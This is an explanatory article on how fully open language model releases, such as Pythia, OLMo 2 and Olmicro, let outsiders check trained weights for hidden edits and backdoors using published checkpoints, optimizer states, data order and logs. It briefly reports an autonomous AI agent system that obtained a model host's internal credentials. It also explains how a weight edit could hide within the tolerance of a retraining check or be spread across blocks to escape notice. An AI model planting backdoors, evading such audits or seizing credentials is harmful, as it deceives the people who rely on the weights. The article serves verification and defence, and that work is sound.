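# Fully open language model releases: checkpoints, logs and data order as evidence of how the weights were made

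## What a training run leaves behind, and what counts as an undetected edit

A fully open language model is one whose developer publishes the training data and code along with the finished model. A few developers, the best known being the teams behind Pythia, LLM360 and OLMo, also published copies of their models saved at many points during training, logs of the run and, to varying degrees, the order in which the data went in. They did this mostly so that researchers could study how language models learn. The same material is useful for security, because an outsider can retrace part of the training and check whether it produced the published model or whether somebody altered the model along the way.

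How much such a check can establish depends on what goes into a training run and what stays behind afterwards.

### How training produces the weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a passage of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Everything the model can do depends on the values of its weights, the adjustable numbers in the function. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes a family of models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights.

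Training begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. Each step uses a batch, a fixed number of passages from the training data. The program measures the loss, which is higher when the model gives lower probability to the tokens that come next. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change for a small increase in each weight, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Biderman and colleagues used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens at every step, about 2.1 million tokens, so a run over 300 billion tokens took 143,000 steps.

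The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the weights. The Pythia developers used Adam, a common choice. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and these averages are the optimizer state. Leaving aside a correction that matters only early in a run, and writing $g_t$ for the gradient of one weight on batch $t$, the rule is:

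$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $w$ is the weight, $m$ and $v$ are the two averages, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets how far weights may move at step $t$. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how quickly old gradients lose influence on the averages, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

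Suppose a model has a single weight, with invented numbers throughout. At step $t$ the weight is 0.5, Adam's averages are $m = 0.02$ and $v = 0.001$, the learning rate is 0.001, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are 0.9 and 0.95. Batch $t$ gives a gradient of 0.1. The new averages are 0.028 and 0.00145, and the weight decreases by about 0.00074, to 0.49926. Now suppose someone has the weight and the batch but has lost the averages, and restarts Adam. Its early-step correction makes the first move equal to the learning rate, so the weight becomes 0.499. That move is about a third larger than it should be, even though the weight and the batch are the same.

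Step $t$ of training takes the weights, the optimizer state and batch $t$, and produces the weights and optimizer state at $t+1$. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, formalizes a simpler version in which a training step is a function of the weights and a batch. A whole run applies this function repeatedly. If the function always gives the same output for the same input, the starting weights and the list of batches determine the final weights.

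The function also depends on settings that are easy to get wrong. The learning rate, for example, follows a schedule over the run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) raised it to 0.00045 over the first 667 steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. Their program also skipped the update whenever a gradient was unusually large, which happened on 10 of 80,957 steps. Someone who repeated those ten steps without knowing the rule would get different weights and might suspect tampering.

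The seed is the number from which a program derives its random choices, mainly the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. Publishing the seed does not always reveal the data order. As Donaghy and colleagues point out, an ordinary data loader delivers batches in a different sequence if the number of parallel processors changes, and processors from different makers can draw different random numbers from the same seed. According to *TabOmics* (2026), which describes a small model for biological tables rather than for language, its developers recorded their random seeds but ran several training stages before fixing another seed that Python uses internally, so nobody can now regenerate the synthetic training tables of those stages exactly.

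### Checkpoints, logs and the rest of the record

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a hardware failure, but this requires more than the weights, as the example with one weight shows. Berghoff defines a checkpoint as the step number, the weights and anything else the next step needs, such as the state of the random-number generator. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that developers keep a "training transcript" that inspectors could check. It would contain the settings and seed, the batches in order and the intermediate checkpoints. He notes that with an optimizer like Adam, it should also include the optimizer state. Many public checkpoints contain only weights, which are enough for studying the model but not for continuing its training exactly.

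The log is a list of measurements from the run, typically the loss at each step, and often the learning rate and the size of the gradient. Real logs can be incomplete. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) inventories the public loss records for the Pythia models. The record for the 1-billion-weight model is missing its first 2,000 steps and consists of three pieces joined where the run restarted, and two of the smallest models have no public loss record. Even a complete log is weak evidence by itself, because one loss value per step constrains a billion weights very little, and a developer could make up the numbers. The log is useful because others can check it against the released checkpoints and data order, by loading a checkpoint, computing the loss on the batch that came next, and seeing whether the logged figure agrees.

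The checkpoints, optimizer states, data order, code, settings, seeds and logs make up the training record. When the record is complete, an outsider can start from one checkpoint, train on the published batches and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

### Open weights and fully open releases

Most downloadable models come with almost none of these records. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. These are enough to use the model, but they don't show how it was made. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

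Definitions differ more at the upper end. The same report reserves "fully open" for weights, data and code without restrictions on use, and places BLOOM, which published all three under a restrictive licence, one level lower. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) requires weights, data, code, recipes and "values", meaning a published statement of the principles that guide the model's behaviour. *Instella* (2025) emphasises data recipes and preprocessing scripts, which let others rebuild the training data. From here on, "fully open" means that outsiders have the weights, the training code, and either the training data or the means to rebuild them, because these matter for detecting a hidden change and the licence and values do not. A release can meet this standard and still lack intermediate checkpoints, optimizer states or the exact data order.

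Anyone with the training inputs and the necessary hardware can compute the final weights, but there is no method for working back from the weights to the batches that produced them. Berghoff concluded that the final state of a network in general allows no reliable statement about what happened during training. Shavit gives the extreme example of a developer who claims that a set of trained weights was simply the random starting point and that no training took place. Tests of the model's abilities, or of how random its weights look, would expose that lie. A subtler lie, about one data source or a few hundred steps out of a hundred thousand, would leave no such obvious evidence.

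Testing the finished model's behaviour does not rule out an edit either. The worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. There are so many possible inputs that tests will probably miss a trigger the tester does not know, as Berghoff noted about neural networks in general.

### Edits to the weights and poisoned data

Suppose a developer has published two successive checkpoints, A and B, and the thousand training batches between them. If nothing else changed the weights, training from A on those batches with the published code reproduces B, up to small numerical differences. An edit is a change to the weights that the published data and code did not produce. It is undetected if no check flags it.

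The simplest way to make an undetected edit is to open the checkpoint file and change some of the weights. Another is to pause the run, train for a while on text that is not in the published data, and then resume without disclosing the extra training. In both cases the record does not fully explain the weights in B. Berghoff considered a variant in which an attacker reports an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints but actually took many more, on malicious data. Donaghy and colleagues cite work indicating that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, so the extra training need not be long.

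Where a mismatch appears depends on when the weights were edited. Let C be the checkpoint after B. If someone altered the weights during the run, between A and B, the run continued from the altered weights. Retraining from A will not reproduce B, but retraining from B will reproduce C, and every later checkpoint will look regular even though the effects of the edit are still in it. If someone instead replaced the stored copy of B after the run had finished, the stretches from A to B and from B to C will both show a mismatch, because C was trained from the original B. If someone replaced only the final checkpoint, which is the file most people download, only the last stretch will show a mismatch.

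The developer is best placed to make an undetected edit, because it controls the machines, can alter the weights at any step, and writes the log that describes the run. An employee or intruder with access to the training cluster has some of the same power, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Someone with access only to the hosting account can make a cruder attack by replacing files after publication. Hugging Face, which hosts models from Biderman and colleagues and many others, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, had obtained several of its internal credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Someone with a token that permits uploads could swap a checkpoint without touching the training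 run, but they could not change copies that other people had already downloaded, so comparison with an old copy would reveal the swap. That comparison does not help against a dishonest developer, because the first copy anyone downloads may already contain the edit.

Poisoned data are a separate matter from edits because the training record is still truthful. Someone may plant malicious pages on the web, and a developer may collect them, train on them and publish them with the rest of the dataset. The resulting model could have a backdoor as harmful as one added by an edit, but the listed batches are the ones used, and a rerun reproduces the weights, backdoor included. Berghoff stresses that verifying the training procedure shows only that the stated data were used. Someone still has to examine the data to find out whether they are harmless. Donaghy and colleagues accept the same limit for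 their own model, whose audit lets people know which data shaped it but does not remove any bias in those data. If a developer trains on one dataset and publishes another, however, the change counts as an edit because the published data did not produce the weights.

### Why a mismatch is not proof of tampering

Two runs with identical code, data and seed usually end with slightly different weights, because computers round as they add and the order of the additions can vary. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real machines keep more digits but also round, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum among thousands of parallel workers whose results may arrive in a different order each time. *Impacts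 of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect on an ordinary processor (CPU). Ten runs of one parallel sum on the same numbers gave five different answers, differing only in the last two of seventeen digits, and forcing a fixed order made all ten agree. Software settings can fix the order on one type of GPU, but they do not guarantee the same result on another type, because different chips divide the work differently, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow during a run.

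Rounding differences can grow a lot over a complete training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-weight model twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. Although nobody had tampered with either copy, the sets of adversarial prompts that defeated their safety training overlapped barely more than those of copies trained with different seeds. Donaghy and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the order of additions in every sum, so any step of their run gives exactly the same bits on different makes of hardware, but their training ran about five times slower than an optimized conventional version.

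For every other release, a checker has to allow some distance between the retrained weights and the published ones. In the usual test, which Shavit describes, the checker retrains from one checkpoint to the next and accepts the result if the distance is below a small tolerance, chosen according to the hardware noise and the number of steps. Honest developers will fail if the tolerance is too tight, but if it is loose enough for all of them to pass, an edit smaller than the ordinary drift between honest runs will pass too.

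## What the releases publish, from Pythia to Olmicro

A checker who reruns part of the training repeats the steps in a segment, the stretch between two consecutive published checkpoints. The number of steps partly determines how far an honest rerun drifts from the published weights. The checker also needs the optimizer state at the start of the segment and the batches in the right order. Developers have mostly prepared their releases for people who study how models learn, and the releases differ considerably in which of these items they include.

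### Pythia set the pattern

Pythia is a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, each twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. For each of the 16 models they saved the random starting weights (step 0), the weights after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then the weights every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. That makes 154 checkpoints per model and 2,464 for the whole suite. They compared this with the fewest checkpoints for any model in earlier suites, which was 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT.

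With about 2.1 million tokens in each batch, 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of a run. The closer spacing at the start has proved useful for studying when models learn word forms. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to correct and incorrect forms, such as "books." and "book." after "I love", at 27 checkpoints for each of six Pythia sizes. The models usually began to learn the correct forms by about 100 million tokens, which is around step 48. Seven of Pythia's checkpoints come before that. If EleutherAI had saved only every 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint after the random starting weights would have come at 2.1 billion tokens.

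The early checkpoints also help anyone checking the weights by retraining. Adam's two averages start at zero, so retraining from step 0 requires no stored optimizer state. The checker can compare the retrained weights with the published ones at ten points within the first 512 steps. Starting from step 50,000 is harder because the averages at that step depend on earlier gradients.

Optimizer states are expensive to host, which is one reason to leave them out. Suppose a developer stores a 12-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight, and Adam's two averages for each weight at four bytes each. Each checkpoint then takes 24 gigabytes for the weights and another 96 for the averages. Including the averages raises the total for 154 checkpoints from 3.7 to 18.5 terabytes, and most people who study how models learn have no use for the extra files.

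The data order is the strongest part of the Pythia record. The Pile has about 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokenizer, but the runs used only about 300 billion. Knowing only that the developers used the Pile is not enough to tell which tenth of it the model never saw, or which passages went into step 70,001. The deduplicated copy has only 207 billion tokens, so those runs went through it about one and a half times and began the second pass near step 98,700. EleutherAI publishes the tokenized text and a script that rebuilds the data loader from the original runs, so anyone can print or save the contents of every batch. Models trained on the same version of the Pile saw the same batches in the same order, so a checker who rebuilds the order once can use it for eight models.

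Biderman and colleagues used this control in their own experiments. They retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of a run, about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, on text in which they had made most pronouns feminine, then measured how much this reduced the models' gender bias. The same procedure, run on the original text, can check a segment for tampering.

### OLMo added checkpoints, stages and an average

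The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, started the OLMo family with similar aims. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ai2 publicly released the pretraining dataset, Dolma, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and intermediate checkpoints.

Ai2's code repository, *OLMo*, has the fullest account of the second generation, OLMo 2. Pretraining had two stages. The first used 4 or 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text, and the second used a much smaller set of higher-quality text. Ai2 published checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps and named each one by its stage, step and token count. For example, `stage1-step928646-tokens3896B` is the 7-billion-weight model at the end of its first stage. Dividing its tokens by its steps gives about 4.2 million tokens per step, twice Pythia's batch. The 1-billion-weight model used 2.1 million tokens per step,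 and the 13-billion-weight model used 8.4 million.

OLMo 2's checkpoints are denser than Pythia's as a share of the training run, but sparser relative to the amount of text processed. A segment of 1,000 steps is 0.7% of a Pythia run and about 0.1% of the first stage of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 run. That OLMo 2 segment contains twice as much text as the Pythia segment, and a segment of the 13-billion-weight run contains four times as much.

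The names also let readers catch errors in the documentation. Ai2 lists one second-stage run of the 13-billion-weight model as ending at step 11,931 after 300 billion tokens. At 8.4 million tokens a step, 11,931 steps come to about 100 billion tokens, so one of the numbers is wrong. The neighbouring runs ended at step 11,931 after 100 billion tokens, so somebody probably copied the step number from them.

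For each run, the repository has a settings file that starts the training with one command, and links to the data files and to logs on Weights & Biases, a service that records measurements during training. Ai2 names the seeds of the second-stage runs and explains that the seed changes the data order. To see the batches, a checker has to run Ai2's loader with the right settings and seed, whereas Pythia's script writes them out directly. The warning from Donaghy and colleagues about changing the number of processors applies here.

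Ai2 marks the repository as out of date and inactive. It directs people who want to train the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 to a second repository, OLMo-core, because it trained that model with a new program. Anyone checking a run has to find the version of the program that was current at the time, which may be neither the first nor the last in the repository.

The second stage ended in an unusual way. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-weight model three times on the same 50 billion tokens, in three different orders, and averaged the results. If $w_{42}$, $w_{666}$ and $w_{42069}$ are the values of one weight at the end of the three runs, with the seeds as subscripts, the released value is:

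$$w_{\text{final}} = \frac{w_{42} + w_{666} + w_{42069}}{3}$$

Ai2 made the 13-billion-weight model by averaging four runs, one three times as long as the others. It trained the 1-billion-weight model three times, but kept the last checkpoint from the run with seed 42 and did no averaging.

Because the released model is the average of three final checkpoints, anyone can download them, average them and compare the result with the released weights. This takes minutes and no training, and any difference beyond rounding means that a file has changed or that the description is wrong. Averaging also makes a rerun harder, because a checker who wants to retrace the second stage has to retrace all three runs. An edit in one run changes the released model by only a third as much, so shifting a weight by 0.03 in the seed-42 run moves the average by 0.01.

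Ai2 later added checkpoints from the beginning of training for the smallest model in *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, including one from step 20,000, after 42 billion tokens. Ai2 made them by training again from the official step-0 weights, and it warns that training is non-deterministic. The extra checkpoints therefore come from a second run, separate from the one that produced the published final model. Retraining from the extra checkpoint at step 20,000 would not reproduce the official checkpoint at step 21,000, even though nobody had tampered with either.

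Ai2 announced the next generation on 20 November, in *Olmo 3* (2025). Shirin Abkenar and colleagues call the base models' three pretraining stages language acquisition, reasoning acquisition and long-context extension, which trains the model to handle longer passages. They put the total at 5.9 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as Pythia was trained on.

In the OLMo 3 report, Ai2 wrote that the release includes "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency" behind the models. Wolfe quotes the passage in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* and adds that people could retrain the models from scratch with these resources. But Shirin Abkenar and colleagues could not follow the start of learning in OLMo 3, because Ai2 had not released checkpoints from early enough in the run. The claim can only cover the checkpoints Ai2 released, and it leaves open how many Ai2 saved and how far apart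 they are.

Ai2 has also published pretraining checkpoints for some related models. The checkpoint names in its model card *OLMo Hybrid 7B* include the stage and step, as they do for OLMo 2. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) used 34 pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. These were taken between step 5,000 and step 1,200,000, about 36,000 steps apart on average, but Ai2 may have published others that the study did not use.

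Model cards do not always match the files in the repository. In *Remove note about checkpoints (only exist for RLVR)*, the user StefanHex reported a mismatch on the page of an OLMo 2 version that Ai2 had trained further to follow instructions. The card's instructions for loading an intermediate checkpoint failed because the repository had no such checkpoint. Only the version from a later stage of training seemed to have any. The error is harmless, but it is a reason to check the list of files before relying on the card.

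### Continued models and promised files

Pythia and OLMo 2 started from random weights. A developer can also continue training an existing model, in which case the new model's record covers only the last part of its history. The Swiss project Apertus did this in October 2026. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project started from its finished Apertus 1.0 models, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens and released in September 2025. The project trained the 8-billion-weight model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-weight model on about 2 trillion more, adding images and audio to the text. About four fifths of the smaller model's pretraining therefore happened under the earlier release, and anyone retracing all of it needs both releases.

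The second run started from the weights of Apertus 1.0, which had a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Xu and colleagues added 200 reserved entries, 131,072 codes for images and 4,096 codes for audio, bringing the total to 266,440. A language model keeps a row of weights for each token, so the new model began with 135,368 rows whose starting values the old weights do not determine. To reproduce the start of the second run exactly, a checker would need to know how the developers filled these rows and, if they drew random numbers, which seed they used.

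Images and audio also add a step to reconstructing the data. Xu and colleagues converted them into tokens once, before training, with tokenizers they release. Anyone checking the data from the original images has to obtain the same tokens, and a small difference in the conversion would change the batches even if no one had altered the model.

The project releases the training code, the data preparation code and a list of the datasets with their versions and licences. Xu and colleagues write that outsiders can retrace every stage from this material. They keep "major intermediate checkpoints" as branches (separate versions of the files) in the repositories of the two final models. "Major" could mean a checkpoint every few hundred steps or one for each stage, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to repeat a segment of training.

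Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that joined the Instella family in September 2026, also has public intermediate checkpoints. The mixture-of-experts study mentioned above compared individual neurons at six of them. For OLMoE, the study used 34 checkpoints, which gave a much finer view of that model's pretraining.

LLM360, one of the first projects to publish a training record with its weights, released Amber and Crystal in 2023 and K2 later. K2-V2 followed in December 2025 and K2 Horizon in September 2026. *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), is the model card for a mixture-of-experts model in the K2 Horizon family. The model has 36 billion weights and uses 4 billion of them for each token. As of 3 September, IFM had written on the card that the final checkpoint was released and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be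 released", but it had given no date.

The card also lists "Fully open" among the model's highlights, but on that day the model was only open-weight. Outsiders could run the final weights but had neither the data nor the training code, so nobody outside IFM could have checked any of the training steps. The promise covers most of what a rerun requires, but it does not mention optimizer states or the order of the batches.

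### Olmicro returns to a suite of small models

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents a direct successor to Pythia. Ai2 points out that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and accepts at most 2,048 tokens. Findings from Pythia may therefore not hold for current models. Olmicro's five base models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, were all trained with the same recipe, and accept up to 64,000 tokens.

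Pretraining ranged from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. Each model then went through mid-training on 100 billion carefully chosen tokens and a long-context stage on another 100 billion. Ai2 released 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across the five models and three stages. It saved one every 1,000 steps, except in the long-context stage of the four smaller models, where it saved one every 5,000.

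The five runs together used about 11.3 trillion tokens, and Ai2 published one checkpoint for every 6.6 billion tokens on average, about three times Pythia's spacing. The spacing for a particular model may differ from this average because it depends on how many tokens went into each step. Olmicro has fewer checkpoints than Pythia's 2,464, although its runs used over twice as many tokens as the 16 Pythia runs, which used about 4.8 trillion.

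The release also goes further than Pythia's by including training states with the optimizer state. Park (2026) lists them in *Olmicro*, a Korean summary of the announcement and the technical report, alongside the data, code, logs and evaluation outputs. Ai2 says that researchers can use the checkpoints to resume training, which requires those states. The release does not include the models that Ai2 trained further to test their mathematical reasoning, or the code for that training.

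Ai2 also changed how one stage leads into the next. According to Park, it had trained OLMo 3 as one continuous run and carried the optimizer state from stage to stage. For Olmicro, it lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of each stage, then loaded only the weights into the next stage and started a new optimizer. Ai2 wanted researchers to be able to begin a mid-training experiment from any pretraining checkpoint. Because each new optimizer starts with empty averages, a checker can also start from the published weights alone at two points in each run besides step 0. This isn't possible at OLMo 3's stage boundaries.

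The small models take little enough computing power to retrain completely. Park cites the technical report's estimate that, on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, all three training stages would take one day for the smallest model and 103 days for the largest. Ai2's estimate assumes that the processors reach half their theoretical speed. It fits the rougher numbers in Ai2's announcement, which gives about a day for pretraining the smallest model and a week on 16 machines for training the largest. A university group could therefore repeat the whole run for the smallest model, although it would still have to get the batches in the right order.

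### The records side by side

The table compares the releases on the items needed for a rerun. "Not found" is weaker than "no" because the developer may have put the item in an appendix or a repository, or may supply it on request.

| Release | Steps between checkpoints | Tokens between checkpoints | Optimizer states | Data order | Seeds | Logs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023), 16 models | Powers of two to 512, then 1,000 | 2.1 billion after step 1,000 | Not found | Exact, from a script | Not found | Incomplete | Public; version not found |
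| OLMo 2, 1B, 7B and 13B | At most 1,000 | At most 2.1, 4.2 and 8.4 billion | Not found | Data files and settings; the loader produces the batches | Given for stage 2 | Public | Public; version not found |
| OLMo 3 (2025), 7B | Not found; earliest steps missing | Not found | Not found | Data public; exact order not found | Not found | Reported for the OLMo family | Public; version not found |
| K2 Horizon 36B, on 3 September 2026 | Final checkpoint only; others promised | None | Not found | Data promised; exact order not found | Not found | Not found | Promised |
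| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | "Major" checkpoints; spacing not found | Not found | Not found | Dataset versions listed; exact order not found | Not found | Not found | Public; version not found |
| Olmicro (November 2026), five models | 1,000; 5,000 in the long-context stage of the four smaller models | About 6.6 billion on average | Published | Data public; exact order not found | Not found | Public | Public; version not found |

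Pythia has the best record of the data order and Olmicro the best record of the optimizer. No release in the table clearly supplies both. With Pythia, a checker can read the batches between steps 50,000 and 51,000 but may have to approximate Adam's averages at step 50,000. With Olmicro, the averages are available, but the checker has to regenerate the batches from the data and the code. Which gap is worse depends on how good the substitute is. If the data loader behaves differently on another machine, the batches are wrong at every step. Missing averages do most of their harm in the first steps, because old gradients count for less and less in Adam's averages, but the resulting error in the weights remains.

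The code column shows that every developer except IFM had published its training program. Programs change during a long project, however, and a rerun needs the version the developer used at the time, down to details such as the rule for skipping unusually large gradients. Names like GPT-NeoX and Megatron-LM identify the software but not the version.

### A survey of 41 releases

A broader measure of openness is how much a developer has documented about pretraining, whether or not anyone can rerun it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examines 41 model entries from 17 families, where an entry is a release or a group of variants that share documentation. It classes 27 entries as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible, meaning that the developer gave substantial access to the training code and to the data or the means to rebuild it. The 14 include the Pythia suite, three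 generations of OLMo, the first Apertus, BLOOM, Amber, K2, K2-V2 and two models from Marin, an open development project. The search closed on 29 August 2026, before K2 Horizon, Instella-MoE, Apertus 1.5 and Olmicro were released. Crystal is also missing, as is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model that Ai2 compares with Olmicro.

Islam and Zaman took 24 criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose. Seven cover data sources, three data processing, five the properties of the corpus, four computing resources, three training methods, one the earlier models a model depends on, and one the overlap between training data and test questions. An entry got a point for each criterion that its technical report or other official documents met in full. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and then both authors checked every decision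 against the documents, one after the other. Because the second check started from the results of the first, the two checks don't measure how far independent coders would agree.

The 14 open-source entries scored between 14 and 18 points, with a mean of 16.07. The 27 open-weight entries scored between 1 and 10, with a mean of 5.19. Islam and Zaman warn that part of this gap comes from their method, because they used access to code and data both to group the entries and to score them.

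All 14 entries met the three criteria on data processing, the one on whether outsiders can replicate the data, and the one on access to the training code. They also met a criterion on describing the stages of development, as did every open-weight entry. None of the 14 documented the mix of languages in its corpus well enough for a point, and only three did so for the mix of subject areas. No entry in either group met the criterion on external access to the data or the one on overlap between training data and tests.

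Islam and Zaman awarded no half points, so a developer who reported overlap for some tests but not all got a zero. They also judged only what developers had written. Someone with the data files could measure the proportion of each language in a corpus even if no report gives it. A zero for external data access therefore does not mean that the data are unavailable, and the same entries got a point for replicability.

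The choice of criteria is the bigger limitation for a checker. The criteria cover data, computing power, methods and code, but not intermediate checkpoints, optimizer states, batch order or logs. Cerebras-GPT, a family from the chip maker Cerebras, scored highest, at 18. Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Amber and K2 each scored 17. BLOOM scored lowest in the group, at 14, but its three-point gap from Pythia reflects little of the difference between BLOOM's 8 checkpoints and Pythia's 154. Islam and Zaman state that they did not test whether anyone could reproduce the models.

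The survey is more informative about changes between generations. Islam and Zaman compared each entry with the next one in its family, 24 pairs in all. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. K2-V2 scored 15, two points below K2. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 had the same total, but OLMo 3 gained points on web crawling, subject areas and hardware, and lost points on the final run's computing power, who provided it and the model's dependencies. Ai2 said it had released every "dependency" behind OLMo 3, which may have meant software and data as well as earlier models, but its documents did not meet the survey's criterion for dependencies.

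A developer could lose a point without withdrawing anything. Islam and Zaman credited older documents only if the developer had stated that they still applied to the new model, so an unchanged procedure that nobody mentioned again counted as a loss. They recommend that each release list which earlier descriptions still hold, which have changed and where to find the evidence. A continued model such as Apertus 1.5 especially needs such a list, because most of its training happened before its own release began.

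## Inspecting the published files

Pythia scored 17 points in Islam and Zaman's survey, which was based on developers' documents, but one of Pythia's repositories held the wrong weights for about three years. Anyone can find a fault like this by comparing the published files. None of the comparisons requires training a model, and only one, recomputing the loss, requires any text.

### Hashes

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If one bit of the file changes, the code changes completely. For SHA-256, the usual method, nobody knows a way to make two different files with the same code. Hugging Face shows the SHA-256 code of each weight file it hosts. EleutherAI's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model (#2)*, the page for one change to the Pythia 2.8B repository, lists a new weight file's code and its size, 5,684,693,096 bytes. All 154 checkpoints should be about that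 size, but their codes should differ. A checker can compare the codes without downloading some 875 gigabytes of weights.

The first two checkpoints can be identical for a harmless reason. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists a user's report that steps 0 and 1 had identical weights in every Pythia model. This would happen if the learning rate started at zero and then rose, because the first step would leave the weights unchanged.

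Files with different hashes can contain the same weights. EleutherAI writes on its model cards that the checkpoint at step 143,000 corresponds exactly to the "main" version, the default download. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, a note from an outside project called Pythia Paths, compares the two versions' files for the 70-million-parameter model trained on deduplicated data. The PyTorch files have the same hash, but the safetensors files do not. A conversion program that wrote the file's header differently could cause this, so the next step is to load both safetensors files and subtract one set of weights from the other.

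Matching file hashes reveal duplicates. Comparing a saved list of hashes with the current ones also shows whether a file has since been replaced, as well as comparing against an old copy of the files would.

### Distances between checkpoints

When two files differ, the gap may be a rounding error or an entirely different model. In 2026, a blog post about retraining Pythia 2.8B, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, used two measures to tell how large it was. Lay all the weights of one checkpoint end to end as a list $a$, and those of another as a list $b$. Then:

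$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} \qquad\qquad L_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them. For a model with two weights, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96 and a distance of 1.41. Comparing (3, 4) with its double, (6, 8), gives a cosine of 1 but a distance of 5, so computing both is useful.

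A cosine of 0.99 between two models' weights at step 143,000 suggests that one is a copy or a slightly altered version of the other, but at step 1,000 it means only that neither has trained for long. The post compares the first versions of the standard and deduplicated 2.8B models, which came from two separate runs. Their cosine was 0.993 at step 1,000, 0.476 at step 16,000, 0.367 at step 64,000 and 0.427 at the end. Unrelated random weights have a cosine near zero, so the two runs probably began from the same starting weights and drifted apart.

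Within a single run, neighbouring checkpoints should be close but not identical, and the distance between them should change gradually. A checkpoint from another run stands out, but a small edit may not. If two neighbours are normally 100 apart and someone shifts the second by 10 in a direction unrelated to training, the new distance is $\sqrt{100^2+10^2}\approx 100.5$, an increase of half a percent that is easy to miss.

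Measuring each part of the model separately helps reveal an edit. If training moved each of 100 equal blocks of weights by 10, an edit of 10 in one block raises that block's distance from 10 to 14.1. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the edit over all the blocks.

### File formats and the loss

A repository often holds the same checkpoint in more than one format, and programs differ in which one they load. If the formats disagree, two people who ask for the same checkpoint can get different models. If they agree, both can still be wrong, because one may have been converted from the other. In the main version of Pythia 2.8B, for example, an automatic conversion program added a safetensors file alongside the existing PyTorch file, and the program's name suggests that it worked from the PyTorch file. Hugging Face's "Safe" label on some files concerns malicious code and does not mean that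 anyone has compared the weights.

The last check is to recompute the logged loss from a checkpoint. A training program usually measures the loss just before it adjusts the weights, so the loss logged for step 5,001 should match the loss recomputed from the checkpoint saved at step 5,000, up to rounding. If the early checkpoints are copies of the final model, the recomputed loss will be far below the logged one.

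A reader can check the step 0 checkpoint without a training log. Pythia's models assign probabilities to 50,304 tokens, and random weights should do about as well as giving every token the same probability, so the loss should be close to $\ln 50{,}304 \approx 10.8$. If a file labelled step 0 has a loss of 2, it holds a trained model.

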